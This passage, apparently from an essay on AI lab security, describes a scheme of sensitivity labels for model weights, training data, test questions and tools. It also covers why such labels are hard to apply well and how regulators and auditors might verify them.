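A system of sensitivity labels would cover any asset. luiscosio, who has worked on level 5 security, describes a framework in which a company labels its weights, training data, test questions, software tools and settings by how sensitive they are. The label determines who can use an item, where it can run and whether two people have to approve its use. The framework could also cover chip designs, and a company could lower a label once a technique became public. RAND's third insight level already calls for labels on documents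 and files.

Labels only work if people apply them well. Ding's lawyers said that Google labelled its confidential material incoherently. Researchers often can't tell at first which result will matter, and nobody can label a conversation. Regulators and customers also can't tell from internal labels how secure a company is.

It is probably best to use labels inside the company and separate levels for reporting to outsiders. The company would have to state which assets each level covers and how it chose them. Any model trained on labelled secrets should carry the strictest of their labels, since anyone who can question the model may be able to learn those secrets. A regulator could require all this without deciding which techniques should be secret, but an auditor would need to see the list of protected insights to check that it wasn't nearly empty.
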